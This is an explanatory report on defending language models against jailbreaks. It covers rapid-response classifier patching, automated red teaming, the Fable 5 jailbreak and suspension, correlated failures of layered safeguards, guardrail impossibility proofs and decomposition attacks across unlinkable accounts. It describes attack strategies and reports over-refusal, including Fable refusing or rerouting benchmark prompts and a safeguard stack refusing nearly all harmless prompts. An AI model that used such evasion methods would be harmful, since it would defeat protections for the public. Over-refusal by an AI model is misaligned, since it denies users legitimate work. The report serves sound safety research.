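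Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could recognise a harmful answer afterwards but not in time to stop it. They gave each defence a few successful attacks from every strategy, then tested it in two ways. The "in-distribution" test used the same strategies on new harmful requests. The "out-of-distribution" test also altered the strategies, for example by using a different code or hiding the request in a different kind of task.

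The study compared five defences. For each jailbreak strategy, Llama 3.1 70B made 1,000 attempts to write a variant. In each attempt, it first summarised how the original attack worked, then applied the same idea to another request.

| Defence | How it uses the attacks and their variants | Result on altered attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Retrains the guard classifier on them, together with harmless prompts | Best of the five |
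| Regex | Has a language model write text patterns that match them | Much weaker than on familiar attacks |
| Embedding | Converts prompts to lists of numbers and trains a simple classifier on those | Much weaker than on familiar attacks |
| Guard few-shot | Shows the guard the five stored attacks most similar to the new prompt | Held up better than regex and embedding |
| Defence prompt | Adds a reminder to the user's prompt that neutralises the attack | Sometimes better than on familiar attacks |

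Guard fine-tuning performed clearly best. Given one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6 per cent on familiar attacks and 93.6 per cent on altered ones. If half of each kind had succeeded before, 0.2 per cent of familiar attacks and 3.2 per cent of altered ones would succeed afterwards, making an altered attack 16 times as likely to work as a familiar one.

The paper's headline claim of a more than 240-fold reduction in the success of familiar attacks is less precise than it sounds. One strategy never worked on GPT-4o, which leaves 17 pairings of strategy and model. At 100 requests each, that makes about 1,700 attacks, so a 99.6 per cent reduction would leave at most about seven successes. With twice as many successes, the reduction would still exceed 99 per cent but would be only about 120-fold.

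A bigger limitation is that the "out-of-distribution" attacks were altered versions of strategies the defence had already seen. Peng and colleagues did not train the guard on five strategies and test it on the sixth, which would have been much closer to testing it on a new jailbreak. Anthropic says that proliferation also helps against out-of-distribution jailbreaks, though to a lesser degree. This study supports that claim only for variants of known strategies.

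### How many variants, and who writes them

Peng and colleagues tested how much proliferation contributes by showing the defence one example of each attack strategy and varying the number of attempts to generate variants of it. With no variants, they repeated the observed attack to keep the training set the same size. The fine-tuned guard then let through about 12 per cent of attacks, averaged over familiar and altered ones. With 1,000 attempts per strategy, it let through about 1.3 per cent.

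That is roughly a ninefold improvement, achieved with text that a language model can write automatically. Attack success rates against the regex and embedding defences only halved. The defence prompt initially outperformed guard fine-tuning and regex but hardly improved with more variants.

The size of the generator mattered less. Moving from the weakest model (8 billion parameters) to the strongest (405 billion) cut the attack success rate against the fine-tuned guard by about 40 per cent, though not every increase in capability helped. The other defences barely benefited. Peng and colleagues suggest possible explanations including how varied a generator's output is and how strongly its safety training discourages it from writing attacks.

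They also mention that the generator is similar to the model that wrote the original attacks. The results may therefore not apply as well to human attackers. If two language models write similarly, a guard trained on one model's prompts may recognise the other's partly by their style, whereas a person using the same strategy might write quite differently.

Some of the variants were not attacks. In one example from the paper, the generator was meant to disguise a request for a bomb but instead asked for a household device that would warn the neighbours in an emergency. The size of the training sets, about 1,000 prompts per strategy, suggests that the researchers kept such failures and labelled them as jailbreaks. The guard still did well, so it can evidently tolerate some wrong labels, but training on this example makes a classifier more likely to flag harmless requests about emergency planning.

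All five defences increased refusals of harmless WildChat prompts. Guard fine-tuning caused the smallest increase, partly because Peng and colleagues reset the guard's threshold to match its original refusal rate on the training data. The harmless training prompts also came from WildChat, and they acknowledge that the guard may have improved partly by adapting to that dataset. Programmers or chemists whose requests differ from those in WildChat might be refused more often than the test measured.

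### Finding attacks before anyone reports them

Proliferation needs a known attack to copy, but automated red teaming uses a model to search for attacks. An attacker model writes prompts, the defended system answers them, and a judge scores how harmful the answers are. Training or repeated search then makes the attacker produce more prompts like those that succeeded. The developer usually has to reward variety too, or the attacker may find one trick and repeat it.

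Peng and colleagues treated automated red teaming as a separate method that developers could combine with rapid response. In May 2025, Anthropic listed automated red teaming among the improvements it had started making to its classifiers. By 2026, OpenAI was using it on a large scale to train GPT-6 Astra and to look for cyber jailbreaks.

A developer can give its own attacker inside information, which should help it find some weaknesses before outsiders do. There is also some evidence that the benefits carry over to attackers a model was not trained against, from Astra's results against one such attacker.

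One difficulty is that an attacker trained against last month's defence may be useless against this month's. Joint training deals with this by updating the attacker and defender together. In a simple version, the attacker has weights $\phi$ and the defender has weights $\theta$:

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\phi}}\big[J(a,\,f_{\theta}(a))\big]$$

The attacker $\pi_\phi$ writes a prompt $a$, the defender responds with $f_\theta(a)$, and the judge $J$ scores how harmful the response is. Training updates the attacker to raise the score and the defender to lower it. This resembles the adversarial training objective described earlier, but an attacker that keeps learning replaces the search for the worst disguise. As in ordinary refusal training, the developer must also reward helpful answers to harmless prompts.

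In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to play both attacker and defender. Their attacker produced more varied attacks than one trained against a fixed defender, and their defender was more robust than one trained against a fixed attacker. They also argue that if the game reaches an equilibrium, the defender will respond safely to any prompt. However, training may never reach that equilibrium, and a response counts as safe whenever the judge accepts it.

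Neither method guarantees much protection against human attackers, who have beaten defences that did well in automated tests. An automated attacker may stop finding jailbreaks because the defence has become stronger or because the attacker no longer generates new kinds of attack.

### Three days from release to suspension

The best-known repair of a deployed model is Anthropic's June 2026 patch for Claude Fable 5. The company released the model on 9 June after its own staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations had red-teamed it for thousands of hours, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

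Amazon called administration officials two days later, on the evening of 11 June, about a way round the safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also contacted officials that night or the next morning. Amazon's involvement surprised many people because it is a major investor in Anthropic. Nolan (2026) writes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* that it was unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable on its own initiative. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

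The fullest public account of the experiment comes from Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security and a pioneer of bug bounties. Anthropic gave her Amazon's paper and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers gave Fable open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

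Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and provided no details of the threat.

The formal order arrived at 5.21 p.m. It used export controls to bar foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Users lost access by about 10 p.m.

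### Was it a serious jailbreak?

White House adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks said the administration acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction after a patch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic was overconfident, and that the suspension would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

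Officials may also have had another reason for urgency. Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Nolan notes that Semafor could not establish what evidence supported the suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in their conversations.

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. In its statement of 12 June, it said the technique had revealed a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that withdrawing models over such findings would stop nearly all releases by frontier developers. On 30 June, Anthropic disclosed that Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, which it had not mentioned in the earlier statement.

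By then, the company had found that weaker models could match Fable's results. It reported that even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the same exploit demonstration.

But these tests are limited evidence about what else the technique could do. Amazon used known and planted flaws, which let its researchers check the answers but may have been easy to find. If the technique had let Fable apply its full ability to harder code, weaker models might not have matched its results. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any capability unique to Mythos-class models. To show that it could not, Anthropic would need to have tried it on flaws that only those models can find, and its public account describes no such test.

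Moussouris goes further than Anthropic and denies that this was a bypass. She thinks Fable did what defenders need by repairing code and helping to test the repairs, and that trying to prevent this would make Fable worse for them. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026), but the company chose her to read the paper, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it.

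About 100 security professionals, including former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, signed an open letter against the controls, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. The signatories said no real risk justified the suspension, but Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's paper. Their letter is therefore better evidence of how much defenders valued the model than of how dangerous the jailbreak was.

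Other critics objected to the government's methods. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, called the order "simply cartoonish". Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, Nolan reports, warned that it could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. This matters because rapid response depends on people being willing to report what they find.

### The patch and its cost

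While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and that the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic does not say how many cases it tested, how much they differed from Amazon's prompts, or whether it used proliferation to produce the training data.

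The 99 per cent figure is most comparable to Peng and colleagues' test on familiar attacks. Anthropic gave no separate result for altered attacks, which would have better indicated how long the repair might last.

Anthropic also says that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the export controls. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's own experts thought highly even of the safeguards that Amazon had bypassed.

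On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

Besides the patch, Anthropic agreed in the settlement to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to a letter from Lutnick described in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

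Anthropic admitted that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reports that some of this work would temporarily go to Opus 4.8 while the company refined the safeguards. Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase, so outsiders can't weigh the additional false positives against the patch's benefit.

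Fable was already blocking a lot of legitimate work. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model before its suspension because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100 per cent.

Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed. Anthropic's result suggests that the technique can be blocked, but that she was right to expect a fix to affect legitimate users. Amazon's prompts closely resembled ordinary programming requests, so a classifier that blocks their variants will also tend to block legitimate programming requests. In Peng and colleagues' benchmark, many attacks contained conspicuous disguises that are rare in everyday chats, which made it much easier to add protection without causing many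 more refusals.

Some of what Anthropic blocked in June was acceptable again by September, when it let Fable 5.1 search for software flaws.

The Fable case is also a poor guide to the speed of rapid response. The order lasted eighteen days, compared with the one to ten days that Anthropic had expected for most classifier repairs in 2025. But the company needed the government's approval as well as a new classifier, and it hasn't said how long the classifier took. Nobody could use the jailbreak during the suspension either, whereas in an ordinary repair the model stays available and attackers can keep using the technique until the patch arrives.

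### Where retraining falls short

A patch for one jailbreak may not help against the next. If a developer trains a classifier on 1,000 requests disguised as plays, the classifier learns little from them about how to recognise a request split across several files. It may still catch the split request because of its earlier training. Anthropic says that making a model fully robust is probably impossible and that it expects people to find more jailbreaks of varying severity.

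The generator's ability also limits the training data. One encoded variant in Peng and colleagues' paper decodes to a muddled question about network security instead of the intended request for help with hacking. If a generator can't use a code reliably, the classifier will see few good examples of attacks that use it, but an attacker with a more capable model may be able to use the code fluently. Helpful-only models don't refuse to write attacks, but they may still write them badly. Using several generators and asking people to write some of the variants should reduce these gaps.

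False refusals can also build up. If a classifier blocks 0.05 per cent of ordinary exchanges and each of 12 patches adds 0.01 percentage points, it would end up blocking 0.17 per cent, or 1,700 exchanges per million instead of 500. Each patch might look harmless if the developer compares it only with the previous version.

The developer could keep the total constant by raising the blocking threshold after every patch, as Peng and colleagues did when they calibrated their guard. But some attacks blocked at the old threshold would then get through.

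Developers can also use the same loop to remove false refusals. Anthropic did this in August 2026 by retraining Fable 5's biology classifier with more detailed descriptions of permitted uses. Mistakes here could be more serious than in Amazon's demonstration. Anthropic says its assessments show that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities unavailable elsewhere, so weaker models would not offer the same help.

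Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how a rapid response system works may design attacks to exploit it. They leave the details to future research, but attackers could, for example, submit many false reports based on ordinary requests. A developer that retrained on these reports without checking them would make its product less useful. Even an honest report can have this effect if it describes behaviour that many legitimate users need.

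Rapid response also depends on who uses a jailbreak first and for what. Peng and colleagues point out that people may try a new technique on something minor, such as making a model swear, before anyone uses it for serious harm. That gives the developer a chance to fix the weakness in time, unless a capable attacker finds it first.

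## Whether the layers fail independently

Developers combine refusal training, classifiers and monitoring because an attack that gets past one layer may fail against the next. The combination helps less if the layers miss the same attacks.

Suppose each of three layers misses 10 per cent of attacks. If their misses are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all three is:

$$0.1\times 0.1\times 0.1=0.001$$

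That is 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that 2 per cent of attacks fall in a blind spot that all three layers share. Each layer still misses 10 per cent overall, so it must miss about 8.2 per cent of the other attacks. If those other misses are independent, the total is:

$$0.02+0.98\times 0.082^{3}\approx 0.0205$$

About 2 per cent of attacks now get through, roughly twenty times as many as before, although each layer's score when tested alone is unchanged. A fourth layer with the same blind spot would barely help, because almost all the successful attacks come from that blind spot.

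Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate that ten safety techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but would be no better than one technique if they always failed together. They are writing about ways to align AI systems, but the same arithmetic applies to jailbreak filters. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that everyone recommends layers and "nobody says what a layer is worth".

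### Measuring shared misses

For two layers that see the same attacks, the share that both miss is:

$$P=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the layers' separate miss rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. When $\rho$ is zero, we can multiply the two rates. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) say in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that earlier research recommended stacking safeguards without measuring this correlation for any pair.

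*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured whether layers fail independently in systems that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries them out. One layer compared each action with 174 fixed text patterns. The others were language models prompted to act as judges. The table shows, for two pairs of layers, how many of 560 actions that should have been blocked got past both layers.

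| Pair | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the judge failed almost independently, but the two judges missed nearly five times as many actions together as multiplying their individual miss rates would predict, a correlation of about 0.43. Yang also converts each result into an equivalent number of independent layers. Two judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.6 layers, depending on the pair and on whether sending an action to a human counted as a miss. The rules and a judge were equivalent to between 1.8 and 2.1.

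A layer's own accuracy did not reliably predict how much it added to the stack. When Yang added cloud-computing rules to the rule layer, that layer's miss rate fell from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent. But a stack that combined it with three judges caught nothing new, because the judges were already catching the actions that the new rules caught.

The near-independence of the rules might not hold against a real attacker. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the layers, and Yang points out that someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9 per cent of the harmful actions in a collection they weren't written for.

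Many of the layers around frontier models are language models, so the pairs of judges are probably the closer comparison. Activation probes may be an exception, because Cunningham and colleagues found a lower correlation between a probe and a text classifier.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards for Vicuna-7B, a small and now old open-weight model, using attacks that adapted to each defence. The safeguards included a guard classifier, two activation probes, a filter for unlikely text and a system prompt that encouraged refusals. They ran an automated search for jailbreaks on 100 harmful requests.

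When the researchers attacked each safeguard separately, the same requests tended to succeed. Correlations between pairs of safeguards, excluding the guard classifier, ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. But some requests were easier to get the model to answer even without a safeguard, and two runs of the same attack with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62. Allowing for these differences between requests removed 71 per cent of the average correlation, so the original correlations are not strong evidence of shared blind spots.

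The study can't show that any two safeguards share a weakness of their own. This should not reassure developers much, because an easy request can still get past several layers, whatever the reason.

### Removing a layer

In their most informative ablation, Alotaibi and Ahmed removed the guard classifier to see how much worse the rest of the system performed.

| Safeguards in place | Attacks that succeeded |
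|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Best single safeguard other than the guard | 65% |
| All six without the guard | 57% |
| Guard alone | 3% |
| All seven | 2% |

In the ablation, the guard provided nearly all of the protection. But when the researchers switched to a different automated attack, the share of attempts that got past the guard rose from 3 to 19 per cent, even though the second attack made only about a thirtieth as many tries. An ablation can therefore identify the most useful layer against one attack, but it doesn't show how useful that layer will be against another.

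Testing the safeguards individually also made the stack look better than it was. In separate tests, 47 per cent of the requests got past every one of the six layers other than the guard, but 57 per cent got past the six combined. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the difference to interactions between the layers, but part of it must come from chance in the search. At the rates they report, two separate runs against the bare model would both succeed on only about 67 per cent of requests, compared with 74 per cent for one run. The difference is still a good reason to test the assembled system.

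False refusals showed a similar pattern. When each of the seven safeguards was tested alone, 60 per cent of a set of harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones were refused under at least one of them. The full stack refused 83 per cent. On a second set of harmless prompts, it refused 398 out of 400. Most of the layers had added very little security, and a developer could not sell a system that refused so many harmless prompts.

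These results come from small models and single-turn attacks, so the percentages don't apply to frontier systems. Sharma and colleagues' comparison of the same model with and without classifiers is the closest to an ablation among the frontier tests described earlier. It shows what the classifiers add to refusal training, but not what refusal training still adds when the classifiers are in place.

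Ablations are especially easy to misread in a cascade, because the result depends on what the tester does with the exchanges the removed classifier would have checked. A second classifier might receive 1,000 suspicious exchanges, ten of which are attacks. If the tester removes the classifier and releases all 1,000, the ten attacks get through and the classifier seems essential. If the tester blocks all 1,000 instead, no attacks get through and the classifier seems to add no security, although 990 legitimate exchanges are also blocked.

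*Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) found that one component's measured contribution varied 56-fold depending on this choice and on what counted as a block. It examined 19 layered defences and found no report for any of them of what share of the traffic reaching each stage was attacks. It recommends publishing that share and testing the system with the component replaced by a fixed verdict, such as always "allow".

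### An attacker keeps what works

An average miss rate describes attacks drawn at random from a test set, but a real attacker searches for one that works and then uses it again. If each try has an independent chance of one in 1,000, the probability of at least one success in 1,000 tries is:

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 0.63$$

An attacker facing the three independent layers in the first example would need 693 tries for an even chance of success, but only 34 with the shared blind spot. If the successful technique is a universal jailbreak, the attacker's next harmful request has a far better chance of succeeding than one in 1,000.

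Real jailbreak attempts aren't independent of one another. A skilled attacker learns from failures and may succeed sooner, while someone who keeps rewording the same bad idea may never succeed. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite McKenzie and colleagues (2026), who defeated a safeguard pipeline by breaking its stages in sequence.

Developers can make the search harder by banning accounts, without making any classifier more accurate. Suppose a developer bans an account after 20 blocked tries and a replacement takes an hour to set up. A search of 1,000 tries would then use 50 accounts and add about 50 hours. Bans matter more when successes are rarer. At 20 tries per account, the 198,000 queries that yielded one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's probe-based system would take 9,900 accounts. An attacker who wanted to avoid bans would choose each try more carefully, so the real number would probably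 be lower.

Rate limits also slow the search, but an attacker with many accounts can search from several at once. Both measures therefore depend on how hard it is to open accounts that the developer can't link to each other.

Feedback also affects how many tries an attacker needs. If three layers each stop nine tries in ten, beating all of them at once would take about 1,000 tries on average. If the system revealed which layer had blocked each try, and an attacker could beat the layers separately and combine the solutions, about 30 might be enough. Developers can reduce this risk by giving the same message whichever layer blocks a request, or by delaying responses to suspicious accounts. Vague feedback, like hidden fallbacks to a weaker model, also makes it harder for legitimate users to report mistakes.

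### What the impossibility proofs assume

Several researchers have tried to prove that no guardrail can be perfect. In the best-known argument, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology concludes that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will get past it. The proof has since appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, according to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*.

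Vassilev adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. He argues that there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because an attacker can always lengthen one with harmless text. He then picks a large number $n$ and considers the claim that every program able to print a particular forbidden prompt is longer than $n$ bits. Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, so the claim must be true of some forbidden prompts.

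If a checker could prove the claim for one of them, a simple program could go through all possible proofs until it found such a proof, and then print the prompt. This program would need only about $\log_2 n$ bits to store the number $n$, plus a fixed amount for its other instructions. For large $n$ it would be shorter than $n$ bits, which contradicts the claim. So there are truths about forbidden prompts that the checker can't prove.

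However, these truths concern the length of the programs that print a prompt. A guardrail only has to decide whether the prompt is forbidden, and it can do that without knowing anything about such programs. A guardrail that blocked every prompt would stop every attack, and no condition in Vassilev's theorem excludes such a guardrail. His version for models with a limited prompt length relies on the same claim. The argument therefore doesn't seem to establish his conclusion about jailbreaks, even if the conclusion is true.

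*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a guard that must block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one. For a model that can produce any finite text, it proves that a computable guard can do both if and only if an algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks the policy. An algorithm can decide whether text contains a word from a fixed list, but it may not be able to decide whether the text would cause harm if someone acted on it. The paper adds that the result doesn't establish how often guards make mistakes or that they are ineffective.

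*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar result for guardrails that decide which programs an AI agent may run. When the danger lies in what a program does, no algorithm can block every dangerous program and allow every safe one. A finite blocklist will always miss some dangerous programs. A cautious guardrail could still block them all, but it would also block many safe ones, a tradeoff developers already make with a safety margin.

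These proofs assume the guard has unlimited time. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study filters with less computing power than the models they protect. Their main proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool that makes a message quick to hide but slow to recover. They show that someone could build a model that has time to recover a harmful request hidden in a prompt, while a much faster filter can't tell that prompt from an innocent one.

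The proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts are varied enough, and that the filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to its internals. It also concerns a model that the researchers specially designed. They concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but argue that seemingly artificial weaknesses in cryptography have later led to real attacks. The theorem still doesn't show that Claude or GPT-6 Astra has this weakness.

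A filter that reads the model's answer would see the request after the model had recovered it. Ball and colleagues' second theorem covers such filters, even those with more computing power than the model, but it requires a specially built model and a specially chosen definition of harm. Neither theorem directly covers activation probes, because they read the model's internal activity. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety needs more than external filters, which supports using probes and training the model itself.

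*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) notes that in practice filters have to decide quickly and with little computing power, while the model may reason at length. Sending suspicious cases to a large classifier or a reasoning monitor reduces this difference, but only for the cases that the first stage flags.

None of these results shows how hard it is to find a jailbreak. A proof that one exists holds whether finding it takes minutes or centuries. Vassilev says that his proof gives attackers no method for finding one and leaves developers room to harden their systems.

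### Harmful projects made of harmless questions

Some harmful projects can be split into questions that a developer would want its model to answer. Every layer that checks one exchange at a time may judge each question correctly and still fail to stop the project. Better classification of single requests can't remove this shared weakness.

Earlier work by Glukhov and colleagues and by Jones and colleagues showed how harmless-looking answers can be combined into a harmful one, including when a weaker model passes parts of a task to a stronger one. The natural defence is a monitor that considers a user's requests together. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, agree that this can work if the monitor sees all of a project's requests together. They then ask what happens when the attacker spreads the requests across accounts that the developer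 can't link.

In the simplest case, the attacker has a fixed plan and never retries, and the outcome depends on how honest users behave. If the honest users who ask such questions usually have established accounts, the monitor can block new accounts that ask them while refusing few honest users. If honest users often ask from new accounts too, the monitor can't tell them from attackers, and every gain in security brings more false refusals.

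Even if the layers fail independently, an attacker can get past them by retrying. As long as the monitor may refuse only a small share of honest requests, an attacker who can keep trying from new accounts will eventually get every piece of a harmful task. Sun and colleagues prove this even for an ideal monitor that knows exactly what each request would contribute to the task.

They also tested ten monitoring policies on 91 software tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of functionality. A policy could refuse at most 1 per cent of those requests and 0.5 per cent of unrelated traffic. None stopped the attacks within these limits. On types of task that were new to the defences, at least 99 per cent of attacks succeeded on the first attempt. In a separate test, an attacker who learned only from whether requests were blocked succeeded 99.4 per cent of the time, compared with 47.2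 per cent for one who stuck to a fixed approach.

These figures don't measure how many harmful projects an attacker could divide in this way. The researchers included only tasks that the model would refuse as a whole but should allow in parts, and that the attacker's weaker model could split up. Some steps in making a weapon may have no harmless version. A novice may also not know which questions to ask or how to check and combine the answers, although a second model could help.

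The theorem also assumes a supply of new accounts that the developer can't link, and doesn't account for their price. Sun and colleagues suggest reliable identity checks, a cost for new identities and controls on how people use the answers. Anthropic's verification programme for cybersecurity already checks identity, but only for people who want fewer restrictions. Checking the identity of everyone who asks an ordinary chemistry question would greatly reduce privacy, with only a small chance of catching an attacker.

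### Cost as the target

Defenders can accept all these limits and still argue that they don't need a perfect guardrail. Vassilev himself aims for a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers’ resources". He recommends constant red teaming, regular updates, and plans to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, use this idea to estimate risk. Red-teamers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many answers each person gets over time. The red-teamers keep their accounts, but whenever the developer would have banned one, it adds time to that person's score. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get round the identity checks.

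The developer then estimates how long a harmful project would take without the model, with an unguarded model, and with the guarded one. Suppose these times are 1,000, 700 and 1,100 hours. The safeguards add 400 hours, more than the 300 that the unguarded model saves, so a rational attacker would do better without the model. If the safeguards added only 100 hours, the model would still save the attacker 200. The developer calculates the added risk by combining these times with an estimate of how many people would be willing to work that long.

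This is a more useful target than a zero miss rate, and it puts classifiers, bans and patches on the same scale. But some of the most important numbers, especially the time would-be attackers are willing to spend, come from expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues model a novice with less than $30,000, so the result would not apply to a government or a well-funded group. The method also assumes that the red-teamers are generally at least as capable as the attackers and have good reason to try hard.

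The effort a jailbreak takes can also fall sharply after release. The first person to find a universal jailbreak may spend 400 hours on it, but anyone who reads about it online can use it in minutes. Clymer and colleagues therefore have their imaginary developer keep red teaming after release, buy jailbreaks on black markets when they become cheap enough for a novice to afford, and retrain its models every 24 hours. An estimate in human hours may also go out of date because a program that searches for jailbreaks can make thousands of attempts unattended.

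## What outside testers still find

If a safety argument relies on jailbreaks being hard to find, the most important number is how long it takes to find a universal one. Developers have published estimates from their own bounty programmes, but they choose the questions, rewards and grading. Outside testers make more of these choices themselves, and their results seem to conflict. By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. In the summer of 2026, FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against each of seven models and found no universal jailbreak for four of them.

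### Ten minutes, then seven hours

AISI red-teams safeguards in partnership with leading AI companies. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it works across a range of malicious requests and gets answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. This standard for answer quality is higher than FAR.AI's, which accepts an answer with half the harmful points on a checklist. AISI's public report doesn't give the share of requests a jailbreak must work on.

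The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 report draws on research on more than 30 systems, but doesn't give the number of systems whose safeguards the institute attacked. It describes two tests in detail, both for biological misuse, on systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first and more than seven hours to break the second, which the institute calls a roughly 40-fold increase in effort.

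The comparison is encouraging, but the two tests partly measured different activities. In the first, the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public. In the second, no public technique worked, so the expert had to develop a new one. The 40-fold figure shows how much longer an attack takes when a developer has blocked the public techniques. It is a weaker measure of how much harder it has become to invent an attack, because nobody timed an expert inventing one for the first system. AISI also doesn't name the systems, so they may come from different developers.

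AISI's expert took seven hours, about one working day, to develop the attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar one. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme reported taking between 27 and 100 hours to find universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's classifiers, although they faced different systems and questions from AISI's expert.

Biology is one of the best-defended subjects. AISI found that the same model could take much less time to break on other subjects, and that the time needed on biology could differ greatly between two recent models. It offers two explanations for the gap between subjects. Some safeguards, such as extra monitoring models, cover only one kind of misuse. Developers can also block a subject more firmly when few people have a legitimate reason to ask about it, which is difficult for cybersecurity because many people do.

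### Cyber safeguards in 2026

AISI's published tests of 2026 concentrate on cybersecurity. In February, AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

That spring, in April or May, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. It also worked in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, so we don't know how well it would have done.

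AISI and OpenAI worked together more closely on GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July. AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the safeguards, and AISI attacked again. OpenAI writes that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing exploits. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate these specific jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

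This account comes from OpenAI, which has little reason to exaggerate how easily outsiders broke its product but does have a reason to stress that the testers had help. They did have a lot of help. AISI could read the chain of thought of the model that checks GPT-5.6's answers and the exact wording of the policy it enforces, and could see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An ordinary attacker sees none of this and would have to work out from blocked answers what had gone wrong. Based on the arithmetic on feedback in the previous section, such an attacker could need many times as many tries, though OpenAI doesn't estimate how many.

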